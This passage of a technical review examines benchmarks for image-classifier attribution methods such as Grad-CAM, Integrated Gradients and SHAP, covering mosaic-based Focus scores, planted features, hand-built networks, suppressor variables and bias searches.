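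Random placement prevents such an artificial gain but doesn't reveal the preference. Averaging the maps of many mosaics with randomly chosen photographs is a more direct check. The contents of the photographs should largely cancel out, so any attribution still concentrated in one place must be due to position. The check needs no target region, and a tester could run it on the maps already computed for the confusion matrix.

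### Why Grad-CAM's score depends on the layout

Grad-CAM's precision also depends on position. Arias-Duart and colleagues found that it is higher when the cats are next to each other, especially in the top row, and, by a smaller margin, higher for the right column than the left. Position affects how accurately Grad-CAM finds the cats, whereas B-cos marks a corner whatever it contains.

A calculation shows how much attribution spilling over borders could contribute. VGG16's last convolutional layer divides a mosaic into 28 × 28 cells, 14 × 14 for each photograph. Suppose Grad-CAM gives every cell on the two cats a value of 1, for a total of 392, and each bordering cell on a dog gets a spill of 0.5 from each neighbouring cat. When the cats are in one row, they share 28 cells of border with the dogs, so the spill totals 14 and precision is 392/406 = 0.97. When the cats are placed diagonally,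 the border is twice as long, so the spill totals 28 and precision falls to 392/420 = 0.93.

Spilling lowers the calculated score more when the map is coarser. ResNet-18's last layer has only 7 × 7 cells per photograph, so the same calculation gives 98/105 = 0.93 for cats in one row and 98/112 = 0.88 for cats placed diagonally. In the Focus benchmark, however, Grad-CAM scored higher with ResNet-18 than with VGG16 on all four datasets. Spilling may lower Grad-CAM's scores slightly, but other differences between the networks clearly matter more.

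The top row's advantage, which spilling can't explain, may come from VGG16 itself. After the last convolutional layer, VGG16 reduces the map to 7 × 7 positions, and its first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position. If cats' faces tend to be in the upper half of the training photographs, the network may have learned to respond more strongly to cat features there. The cats' position would then change the gradients that Grad-CAM uses to calculate its weights.

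Repeating the experiment with ResNet-18 would be a good test of this explanation, because ResNet-18 has no separate weights for the top and bottom. If the top row's advantage disappeared, the cause would be VGG16, not Grad-CAM. Arias-Duart and colleagues ran the experiment only with VGG16 and only with "cat" as the target class.

### Do mosaics agree on the best method?

A score is more useful for choosing an attribution method if different mosaics lead to the same choice. Fresz and colleagues borrowed a way to check this from psychological testing, where researchers ask whether several raters judge the same people alike. Here each mosaic acts as a rater that ranks the methods by their scores. The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

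$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is negative if the mosaics disagree more than chance would produce.

For example, suppose two methods are ranked on ten mosaics, and the same method comes first on nine of them. The rankings differ in 9 of the 45 pairs of mosaics, so D_o is 9/45 = 0.20. D_e is the probability that two ranks drawn at random from all 20, ten firsts and ten seconds, differ. They differ in 100 of 190 possible pairs, so D_e is 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or about 0.62, so a value of this size can mean that one method ranks first on nine mosaics out of ten.

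The table gives alpha for the four methods that produce negative values:

| Score | ResNet50, easy pair | ResNet50, hard pair | ResNet50, ImageNet | VGG11, easy pair | VGG11, hard pair | VGG11, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
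| Specificity | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Fresz and colleagues consider the other scores valuable because they are more reliable than precision. Most of the figures fit this view, but specificity was less reliable than precision on ImageNet with ResNet50, with an alpha of 0.49 compared with 0.61.

Luck should largely decide which method places its attribution best on the hard pair, and alpha for precision and accuracy falls sharply there on both networks. But alpha for recall rises, from 0.89 to 0.98 on ResNet50 and from 0.59 to 0.72 on VGG11. Recall is therefore an exception to the general trend that Fresz and colleagues describe, in which reliability is higher on easier mosaics.

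### How a constant positive share produces agreement

The positive share alone can produce this agreement. Suppose method C always produces 95 units of positive and 5 of negative attribution, and method D produces 60 and 40. Neither can distinguish the breeds, so the amounts on the target dogs vary by chance. In the first mosaic, C puts 50 positive and 2 negative units on the target dogs, and D puts 28 and 21. In the second mosaic, C puts 45 and 3 units there, and D puts 32 and 19.

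| | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mosaic, method C | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| First mosaic, method D | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Second mosaic, method C | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Second mosaic, method D | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

C has higher precision in the first mosaic, and D in the second. C has higher recall in both mosaics, and D has higher specificity in both. Alpha would be 1 for recall and for specificity, even though these two scores rank the methods in opposite orders and neither method has located anything. Fresz and colleagues caution that alpha compares rankings only within one score, and that their scores usually ranked the methods differently.

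The published figures for accuracy support this explanation. Accuracy uses all four cells, as recall and specificity do together, but in these mosaics its chance level is 0.5 whatever the positive share. If negative attribution made the rankings more reliable by adding information about where the evidence lies, accuracy should also have high agreement on the hard pair. But its alpha was only 0.35 with ResNet50 and 0.14 with VGG11, close to the figures for precision.

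Fresz and colleagues' reading still has some merit. The positive share is a real and stable property of a method, so readers can rely on it to predict whether the method will produce negative attribution on new images. On the easy pair, recall may also partly reflect correct placement, because alpha for precision is high there too. Fresz and colleagues state that a reliable score need not be valid, and recall on the hard pair is a good example.

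A tester could separate the effect of placement from that of the positive share by subtracting the positive share from recall in every mosaic and recalculating alpha. Any remaining agreement would be due to placement. In the example, C's recall minus its positive share is 0.01 in the first mosaic and −0.01 in the second, while D's is −0.03 and 0.03, so C and D no longer rank in the same order in both mosaics.

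Alpha also depends on which methods are compared. For precision with ResNet50 on ImageNet, Fresz and colleagues obtained 0.61 with four methods and 0.71 with all eight. The score and the mosaics were the same, but the larger group probably contained methods that were easier to tell apart. A high alpha on one network also doesn't mean that the ranking will hold on another. LIME ranked first on ResNet50, where alpha was 0.71, but not on VGG11.

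### Do methods agree on which mosaics are hard?

A tester might also want to use low scores to find images that a network handles badly. This works only if different methods give low scores to the same mosaics. To check this, Fresz and colleagues ranked the mosaics by precision for each method and compared the rankings of two methods at a time using Spearman's ρ. A ρ of 1 means both methods put the mosaics in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

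On the easy pair with ResNet50, the highest correlation between methods was 0.54, for Grad-CAM with both Grad-CAM++ and LRP. Most of the others were close to 0, and some were negative. On the hard pair, several methods agreed much more closely, with a correlation near 1 between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the methods tend to succeed on different images, but that some of them fail on the same ones. They regard the easy pair as closer to real use and infer that how hard an image is to explain depends more on the method than on the image.

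The low correlations on the easy pair don't fully support this inference. If a method scores between 0.93 and 0.97 on nearly all mosaics, small accidents such as attribution spilling across a border can decide how the mosaics rank. Two methods could then have a correlation near 0 even though both did well on nearly all of them. Noise can also lower the correlation. In Rao and colleagues' grids, blurring the maps made Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM agree much more closely, so when methods seem to disagree about which images are hard, their maps may partly contain the same evidence under different noise.

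The high correlations on the hard pair may also come from the network rather than from a failure of the methods. Suppose the network treats both breeds as "mountain dog". In one mosaic, the two target dogs are large and clearly visible and supply 60% of the evidence for "mountain dog". In another, they are partly hidden and supply 35%. Every method that faithfully locates this evidence has a precision of 0.60 in the first mosaic and 0.35 in the second. The methods' precisions then rise and fall together because they all accurately reflect the same network, which does not separate the breeds.

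Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ would probably agree in any case, because they combine the same feature maps with different weights. SHAP works differently, by hiding patches of the image without using the network's internal values. Fresz and colleagues name all three among the methods with very high correlations on the hard pair. Agreement between methods this different is better evidence that the low scores come from the network. On the easy pair, by contrast, a tester who picked the mosaics with the lowest scores would get a largely different selection from each method, and couldn't tell from one method alone whether the network had trouble with them.

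## Tests in which the relevant features are fixed in advance

A mosaic labels only whole photographs, so nobody knows which parts of a cat photograph the classifier used. Some researchers instead design the training data or the network so that they know more precisely which features matter. This also lets them count relevant features that receive no attribution, which the attribution confusion matrix leaves out.

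### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each combination of ten objects and ten scenes. They then trained one ResNet50 network to name the object and another to name the scene, and checked what each relied on:

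| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives about 10%. The object clearly matters more to the object network than to the scene network, but the table doesn't tell us how much attribution it should get in either. Yang and Kim therefore only compare amounts. They scale each map to run from 0 to 1, keep the positive attribution and average it over the object's region. Three scores follow:

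- The model contrast score is this average for the object network minus the average for the scene network. A method loses points if it misses the object in the object network or marks it in the scene network.
- The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the share of images in which the region gets less attribution with the object than with the original piece of scene. The remaining images count as false positives, and random regions give a rate of about 50%.
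- The input independence rate uses a dog-like patch that Yang and Kim adjusted until adding it hardly changed the network's output. It is the share of images in which the patch changes the region's average attribution by less than 10%. The rest again count as false positives.

Grad-CAM and plain gradients produced the fewest false positives. Most of the other methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave the patch much more attribution than the scene beneath it in over 80% of images. Grad-CAM also had the highest contrast of the methods that score pixels, whereas plain gradients had low contrast. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the dog's edges almost regardless of how much the dog mattered. The results for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation agree with those from the mosaics.

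Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was by training ten scene networks. The first network's training images had a dog in every picture of one scene class, the second's had a dog in every picture of two classes, and so on up to all ten. When only bamboo forests contained dogs, a dog was enough to identify the scene, and removing it lowered the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%.

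Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog followed these drops closely. But the drops are 14 to 21 percentage points for one to six classes and 2 points or less for seven or more, so a high correlation mainly shows that a method separates these two groups of networks.

### Labels that only a planted feature can predict

Even the network that saw dogs only in bamboo forests got 78% right without the dog, so it also used the scene, though how much is unknown. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network trained to recognise scenes could rely on the scene alone, however well an object predicts the label. They also point out that images with the background cut out are unlike the training data, so a network may fail on them for that reason.

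Their solution is to make the original features useless for predicting the label. They take photographs of two bird species, replace each label with the result of a coin toss, and add a watermark to every photograph whose toss came up heads. A classifier that ignores the watermark can only guess, so a classifier with 95% accuracy must be using it. A milder version keeps each label with probability r and flips it otherwise. Without using the watermark, a classifier can't have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r.

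The relevant region has to include places where a watermark could have been. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom. A network could look only at the top and choose the second class whenever it finds nothing there. Attribution on the empty top edge would then be correct, so Zhou and colleagues count both edges as relevant in every image. Their score is the share of absolute attribution in the relevant region F, where s is the attribution of a feature:

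$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

All attribution outside the region counts as a false positive. The score doesn't count misses, so a map that marks only one letter of the watermark can still get 100%.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with five kinds of planted feature: a watermark, blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. Of these networks, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently came close to 100% on them. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the relevant region covered 40% of the image. Chance would give 40%, so SHAP's average is 48% of the way from chance to a perfect score (0.29/0.60), which corresponds to a Focus of 0.74 in a mosaic.

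The SHAP version in this test was Gradient SHAP, which scored no better than chance on the text mosaics. One likely reason for the difference is that Attr% ignores the sign of each attribution. A map with 35 units of positive and 34 of negative attribution in the region, out of 100 in total, would also score 69%. Gradient SHAP may therefore highlight the relevant pixels without showing which class they support.

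The methods were often better at locating a watermark than at locating the place where one was missing. They also did poorly at tracking what a network learned. A network must rely more on the planted feature as its accuracy rises during training, but attribution to that feature rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks.

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. They tested attention weights, which determine how much each position contributes to a network's summary of the text. The network classified over 97% of reviews correctly, but articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%. This network combines each word with its context before it applies attention,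 so the weight on a neighbouring word may partly reflect the article, but a user who read the weights as attributions would still not find the articles.

They also tested rationale models, which select some words and classify the text from those words alone. Here precision is the share of selected words that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant words that the model selects. If the relevant words are a review's 8 articles and the model must select 15 words, it can at best reach a recall of 1 and a precision of 8/15, or 0.53. Most of the models came close to the best possible values. They did worse when only the articles in one half of the review predicted the label. In that case, a model trained by reinforcement learning missed some of these articles and selected irrelevant ones from the other half.

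### Networks with weights set by hand

Even when a network must use planted features to classify images, it can reach perfect accuracy without using all of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to distinguish two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge, and it classified both correctly. When they showed it the objects separately, it was right every time with the edge objects but no better than chance with the central ones. The experiment used only two training images, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

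They therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and is designed to name the most common colour among several coloured patches. The early layers output 1 for every pixel of a given colour and 0 for other pixels, and later layers add up the ones. A final step converts the counts into probabilities, so blue pixels count against "red". The network's design determines the correct sign for every pixel, so there is no doubt about whether there should be negative evidence outside the target region.

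AttributionLab scores a map with "soft" versions of precision and recall. Let a be a pixel's attribution and g its correct value, 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for the rest:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

Precision has the same form as Attr%. Recall differs from TP / (TP + FN) in the confusion matrix because its denominator is the number of relevant pixels, regardless of how much attribution the method gives them, so a relevant pixel with zero attribution lowers recall. If there are four relevant pixels, a map whose only bright pixel is one of them has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25.

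The drawback is that recall depends on the scale of the map. Doubling every attribution would double recall, so Zhang and colleagues first scale each map to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose a method gives four relevant pixels 10, 5, 5 and 5, and one irrelevant pixel 5. Dividing by the largest value gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on the relevant pixels and 0.5 on the irrelevant one. Precision is 2.5/3 = 0.83, recall is 2.5/4 = 0.63, and F1 is 0.71. If the first pixel receives 50 instead of 10, the other values shrink to 0.1. Precision rises to 0.93, but recall drops to 0.33 and F1 to 0.48, so the method appears to miss relevant pixels whose raw attributions haven't changed.

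This matters because a method fails the AttributionLab test if its F1 is below 0.5. The results depended heavily on settings:

| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | when the score ignored signs | when the score treated positive and negative attribution separately |
| LIME | with patches from two segmentation programs | with patches from a third |
| Integrated Gradients | with the true background colour as baseline | with a black baseline |
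| Occlusion, which covers parts of the image | with the true background colour | with black |
| Grad-CAM | on positive evidence, with a blurred answer key | – |

Passing such a test isn't strong evidence that an attribution method identifies the relevant features. If relevant pixels cover a share p of the image, a map that highlights every pixel equally has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p). This score reaches 0.5 when p is one third.

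DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This supports the explanation that methods that work on single pixels get lower mosaic scores because their signs alternate, rather than because they misplace attribution.

Integrated Gradients failed because the background, with a value of 20 in each colour channel, differed from the black baseline and could therefore receive attribution. Using the background colour as the baseline makes this difference zero, so the background receives no attribution. Photographs don't have a uniform background, so this fix doesn't carry over to them directly.

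AttributionLab also checked deletion and two similar tests by comparing their rankings of the attribution methods with the rankings from the known answers. Zhang and colleagues used one network that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that responds to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. The unpredictable responses lowered the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion and from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion, which adds pixels back in order of attribution. Masked pixels can thus distort the results of such tests, as critics of deletion suspected.

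### Is attribution to a suppressor a false positive?

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform to which researchers can upload an attribution method and have it scored on trained networks. The platform uses the data, rather than the network, to determine which features are relevant. One task is to distinguish a T shape near the top left of a noisy image from an L shape near the bottom right. Both positions count as relevant in every image, for the same reason that Zhou and colleagues include both edges. Another task is to tell round from irregular artificial lesions in brain scans.

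The platform's importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls on the relevant features. It is designed not to penalize an attribution for missing relevant features, because a network may need only part of the T. A second score compares the highest-ranked pixels with the relevant ones, and a third measures how far the attribution would have to move to match them. Clark and colleagues report that popular methods often do little or no better than random baselines in such benchmarks, and that some do worse than simple edge detection.

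They blame this partly on suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the label but help a model cancel noise in features that do. In a photograph, for example, a network may use background pixels to estimate how bright the lighting was and correct the brightness of the object.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let d be a disturbance such as lighting, with mean zero and independent of y. The model sees two features:

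$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Only x₁ contains information about the label. Knowing x₂ alone doesn't help at all. But a linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ outputs

$$f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w_1 y + (w_1 + w_2)\,d$$

If the variance of d is σ², the average squared error is (w₁ − 1)² + (w₁ + w₂)²σ². It is zero only if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The best model therefore gives the suppressor as much weight as the informative feature, with the opposite sign.

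When y = 1 and d = −3, x₁ = −2 and x₂ = −3, so f = −2 + 3 = 1, which is correct. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give x₁ an attribution of −2 and x₂ an attribution of +3. Clark and colleagues' definition makes x₁ the only relevant feature, so importance mass accuracy is 2/5 = 0.40, and all the positive attribution is on the "wrong" feature. A map that gave 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂ would get a perfect score, but it would be badly wrong about the model, because setting x₂ to zero would change the output from 1 to −2.

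Clark and colleagues base their argument on how people use explanations. A doctor who sees healthy tissue highlighted in a brain scan may conclude that the disease affects it, even though the network only used it to correct for the surrounding anatomy. The researchers also argue that interpreting a model that combines several features requires knowing the distribution of its training data, and that methods score better on faithfulness tests when they attribute importance to suppressors such as this tissue.

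Zhang and colleagues define a faithful attribution as one that reflects the features influencing the output, and the suppressor influences it. An engineer would need to know this, because if the sensor that supplies x₂ broke and returned zero, the model would make mistakes that a map showing only x₁ could not explain. Clark and colleagues accept that trained networks use suppressors, so a method may score low on EXACT even though it has described its network accurately.

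One definition concerns which features are related to the label, and the other concerns which features the model uses. An attribution method receives the model and an input, but often nothing that would reveal how a feature relates to the label across the dataset, so it seems unreasonable to call its output incorrect for not showing that relationship. Clark and colleagues' warning is still important for anyone who uses attribution maps to look for causes or symptoms of a disease.

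Suppressors also cast doubt on some of the results from planted features. Zhou and colleagues assume that nothing outside the planted region can contribute to high accuracy. But a network would benefit from comparing the centre of a photograph with the edges to recognise that the centre is darker than it should be. The edges are then suppressors, and attribution on them would be faithful even though Attr% counts it as a false positive. Recognising a watermark requires much less comparison with its surroundings, so the watermark results are easier to trust.

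Mosaics largely avoid the problem because the target region includes the whole photograph. If x₁ and x₂ were two parts of the same cat photograph, the example would give 3 true positives and 2 false negatives. Focus would be 1, but recall would be only 0.60, even though the map is exactly right about the model.

### Precision and recall without fixed regions

Researchers can't replace an ordinary classifier with a hand-built one each time they want to test an explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, also show that results with planted features depend on how those features are designed. They made two versions of an image dataset, marking the classes with square watermarks in one and horizontal stripes in the other. They then wrote an attribution method for each shape. Each method did well on the version it was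 written for and poorly on the other. These methods were deliberately artificial, but Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP also performed inconsistently in a masking test on the watermarked and the original images.

Li and colleagues propose two scores for an ordinary trained model. Soundness, the counterpart of precision, is the share of attribution that lies on features with predictive information for the model. Completeness, the counterpart of recall, is the share of all predictive information that lies in features with some attribution. Suppose a method assigns attributions of 5, 3 and 2 to three features, and the second has no predictive information. Soundness is then 7/10. If the first and third features contain 4 units and 1 unit of information, and a fourth feature with no attribution contains 5, completeness is 5/10. Unlike soft recall, completeness weights a missed feature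 by its importance to the model.

No one can observe predictive information directly, so Li and colleagues estimate it from accuracy. They assume that if the model performs better with one set of features than with another, the first set contains more information. To measure soundness, they add features to the input in order of attribution and pick out those that hardly improve accuracy.

This avoids planted features, but it again uses incomplete images that the model never saw in training. The order in which features are added can also matter. In the suppressor example, adding x₂ first leaves accuracy at chance, so x₂ looks useless, but adding it after x₁ can raise accuracy to 100%.

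### Where the ranking reverses

The sharpest disagreement with the mosaics comes from Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*. They also built a network by hand. It recognises small patterns in a three-by-three grid, and its classes depend on which patterns appear in which positions. Their counterpart of precision for positive attribution also takes into account how close each value is to the correct one. The table compares it with the mean Focus on ImageNet mosaics with ResNet-18:

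| Method | Focus on mosaics | Precision on the hand-built network |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Much of this reversal comes from the size of the relevant features. Brandt and colleagues enlarged their images by placing each original pixel in a block of four and leaving the other three empty. A map that spread its attribution evenly over exactly the right pattern would therefore have at most a quarter of it on relevant pixels. Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse to show such fine detail, but in a mosaic they only need to highlight the right photograph.

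The test also suits Integrated Gradients unusually well because the empty pixels are black, and with a black baseline the method can't give them any attribution. The true background colour gave it the same advantage in AttributionLab. Neither test shows that Integrated Gradients would find the right pixels in a photograph, where it lacks this advantage.

Grad-CAM scored low partly because of its resolution, but also because it marked every copy of a pattern, including copies in positions that had no effect on the class. It made the same mistake with the second cat in the DiFull grids.

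One class in Brandt and colleagues' test requires certain patterns to be absent from particular positions. None of the 14 methods fully explained predictions of this class. Many of them pass little or nothing back through inactive neurons, so they can't attribute a prediction to a pattern detector being inactive. The same problem arose with Zhou and colleagues' networks when they recognised a class by the absence of a watermark.

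## Low scores caused by the model or by the test itself

When "cat" is the target class, positive attribution on a dog photograph counts as an error even if the network did find evidence for "cat" there. Arias-Duart and colleagues acknowledge that Focus therefore underestimates the reliability of attribution methods. They also use this weakness, because a low score from a reliable method can point to a bias in the network.

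In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) imagine a network that recognises tumours by a small cross at the bottom of the X-ray. A map that marks the cross would look wrong but would be faithful to what the network uses, as in the example of the wolves in the snow.

*ViG-Bias* (2024) measured a similar effect in a classifier for blond hair. A separate program outlined the hair and the face in each photograph, and the researchers compared both outlines with the area Grad-CAM marked. In photographs that conflicted with the classifier's bias, the marked area tended to overlap much more with the face, which suggests the classifier was using the face instead of the hair.

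### Shared and missing evidence

Arias-Duart and colleagues describe two ways a network can lower the Focus of a good map. One is shared evidence, where a photograph of another class contains something the network treats as evidence for the target class. Their example uses Grad-CAM and a ResNet-18 on mosaics of peacocks and common iguanas, with "peacock" as the target class. One mosaic had a Focus of 0.82 and another only 0.49. In the second, most of the misplaced attribution fell on the round shield on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. The shield was hardly visible in the first mosaic.

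Missing evidence occurs when a photograph of the target class lacks the features the network uses to recognize that class. Focus was 0.85 in one mosaic of classrooms (the target class) and kindergartens, but 0.60 in another, which included a classroom without tables that gave the network little evidence.

Both cases also occur in text. Mariotti and colleagues mention a film review that is positive overall but critical in places, so it contains evidence for "negative". A mislabelled sentence may contain no evidence for its label.

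Focus alone can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose a method distributes its positive attribution like this:

| Mosaic | Target photographs | Other photographs | Total | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 40 and 40 | 5 and 5 | 90 | 0.89 |
| Shared evidence | 40 and 40 | 5 and 40 | 125 | 0.64 |
| Missing evidence | 9 and 9 | 5 and 5 | 28 | 0.64 |

Focus can be low because the classes share evidence, which adds false positives, or because evidence is missing, which removes true positives. Total positive relevance rises in the first case and falls in the second, but Focus divides by that total, so the score alone doesn't show which happened. A tester can find out by keeping the four confusion matrix sums for each mosaic, unless the software has already scaled every map to the same maximum.

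Even a correct map doesn't fully explain a model's prediction. *Attention IoU* (2025), which measures bias by comparing attention maps, notes that such maps show only where a model finds information, so they can't separate two attributes in the same place. The network may respond to the shape, colour or texture of the iguana's shield. The shield's resemblance to an eyespot is a plausible guess, which could be tested by recolouring the shield and checking whether the "peacock" score changes.

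### Searching for biases with mosaics

Developers often look for biases by reading through attribution maps, which takes a long time and works best if they already suspect something. Arias-Duart and colleagues use Focus to choose which maps a person should look at:

1. Build mosaics from only two classes, with two photographs of the target class and two of one other class.
2. Calculate the mean Focus for each pair of classes, and select the pairs with the lowest means.
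3. For each selected pair, show a reviewer the mosaics with the highest and lowest Focus. The reviewer judges what the network responded to and whether this would matter for other images.
4. Change the training data if the bias is harmful.

For the peacocks, they suggest adding photographs with the eyespots hidden and photographs of iguanas with clearly visible shields. Both changes should make a round spot less useful for recognising a peacock. For the classrooms, they suggest adding rooms without tables. These proposals are reasonable, but the study doesn't include retraining a network to test them.

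The search can take a lot of computation. Either class in a pair can be the target, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999,000 combinations, compared with 4,422 for the 67 indoor scenes. With so many, some mosaics will have very low scores by chance. The procedure deliberately picks the extremes, so the peacock mosaic's 0.49 is less remarkable than it would be for a mosaic picked at random, even though it is about 4.5 standard deviations below Grad-CAM's mean for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Arias-Duart and colleagues report that they saw the same patterns in several mosaics of these classes, which is better evidence than one low score. Building new mosaics for a suspicious pair would be a further safeguard.

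The third step also relies on the reviewer's judgement. Most of the same researchers later warned in *Assessing Biases through Visual Contexts* (Arias-Duart, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2023) that experts who look for biases in attribution maps may apply subjective criteria and find what they expect.

### A classifier that had learned the background

Nobody knew beforehand what the peacock classifier relied on, so a follow-up to the Focus study deliberately introduced a bias. It trained a classifier only on photographs of cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and confirmed that the classifier had learned to tell indoor from outdoor scenes rather than cats from dogs. Focus fell when the mosaics contained this bias.

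An extreme example shows why. Suppose a method explains "cat" by giving 10 units of positive attribution to every indoor photograph and 1 unit to every outdoor photograph, whatever the animal:

| Cats | Dogs | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | Outdoors | 20/22 = 0.91 |
| Indoors | Indoors | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| Outdoors | Indoors | 2/22 = 0.09 |

The score of 0.09 is the most informative, because noise can't explain a mean far below 0.5. Something must be drawing the attribution towards the dog photographs, and the indoor background is the obvious candidate. A mean of 0.50 is ambiguous, because a useless method would produce it, and so would one that faithfully represents this network.

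The experiment confirms that Focus responds to a planted bias strong enough to replace the intended task. Most real biases are weaker. For example, the network that confuses an eyespot with a shield still recognises most peacocks. The experiment doesn't show how small a bias the search could find.

### Mosaics made from a single class

Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025) developed a related method, XICH, in *Unpacking “Baby”*. XICH fills a mosaic with photographs of one class to find which kinds of photograph attract the most attribution. They use ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on two datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

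XICH first describes each test image by the network's own features, averaged over all positions, and sorts the images of a class into groups with similar features. It then builds mosaics from two groups at a time and runs Grad-CAM on them for the class that all four images share. The dominance of group A over group B is the share of positive attribution that falls on A's images:

$$d_{A,B} = \frac{\text{positive attribution on images from A}}{\text{positive attribution on the whole mosaic}}$$

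Dominance uses the formula for Focus, with a group in place of the target class. Neither group is wrong, so 0.5 means the two receive equal attribution. Santos and colleagues average dominance over 25 mosaics for each pair of groups and use a t-test to check whether the mean differs from 0.5.

For the CIFAR-100 class "baby", faces seen from the front received more attribution than babies seen from the side, which in turn received more than babies lying further away in bed. For "train", colourful trains seen from the side received more attribution than darker trains seen from the front. These differences are a milder form of the missing evidence in the classroom without tables, and XICH can find them without a second class.

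Santos and colleagues also assigned the training images to the same groups. The groups with the lowest dominance tended to have few training images. They take this as a sign that the network's explanations are weak for kinds of image that were rare in training. But the "airplane" class in CIFAR-10 was an exception, and the most dominant groups weren't consistently the largest. Rare images may also be unusual in other ways, such as being dark or blurred. Retraining the network with more images from a weak group would show whether rarity is the cause.

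Five groups give ten pairs per class, so the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 give 1,000 pairs. If no group dominated any other, the statistical test would still flag about 50 pairs by chance at a 5% threshold.

Santos and colleagues also found that dominance didn't correlate with the score or probability that the network gave each image on its own, at least for the two classes they plotted, "baby" and "bicycle". They take this to mean that dominance adds new information. But the result is surprising, because a ResNet's class score is an average over positions and Grad-CAM marks the positions that raise it, so an image with a high score on its own should also receive more attribution in a mosaic.

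Grad-CAM's removal of negative values could weaken this relationship. Label smoothing, which Santos and colleagues used in training to prevent overconfidence, could also weaken it because it may leave little variation between the scores. The network may also treat an image differently inside a mosaic. Santos and colleagues rescale their mosaics before feeding them to the network, whereas the Focus study avoided rescaling to keep visual details at their usual size.

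### Separating the method's errors from the network's

A simple model shows why one low score can't settle whether the method or the network is at fault. Let q be the share of the network's evidence for the target class that lies in the target photographs. Suppose a method places a share m of its positive attribution in proportion to this evidence and scatters the rest at random over a mosaic in which half the photographs are targets. Then

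$$\text{Focus} = mq + \frac{1-m}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{Focus} - \tfrac{1}{2} = m\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A perfect method (m = 1) and a network that finds 70% of its evidence in the right photographs (q = 0.7) give a Focus of 0.70. A poor method (m = 0.5) and a better network (q = 0.9) also give 0.70 (0.45 + 0.25).

High scores are easier to interpret. Grad-CAM reached a Focus of 0.94 for VGG16 on cats and dogs, which requires m to be at least 0.88 and q to be at least 0.94. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.51 on the same network, although the network evidently relied on the right photographs. The formula gives an m of about 0.02, so this low score comes from the method. Comparing several methods on one network is therefore a useful check, provided that at least one of them scores well.

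The bias search relies on the same reasoning. Arias-Duart and colleagues chose Grad-CAM and ResNet-18 because this combination had a particularly robust Focus, so a low score for peacocks and iguanas probably reflects the network. But m might be high on average and low for this pair of classes. The formula also assumes that the method's errors are random, but some methods make systematic errors, such as favoring one corner.

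#### Networks with random parameters

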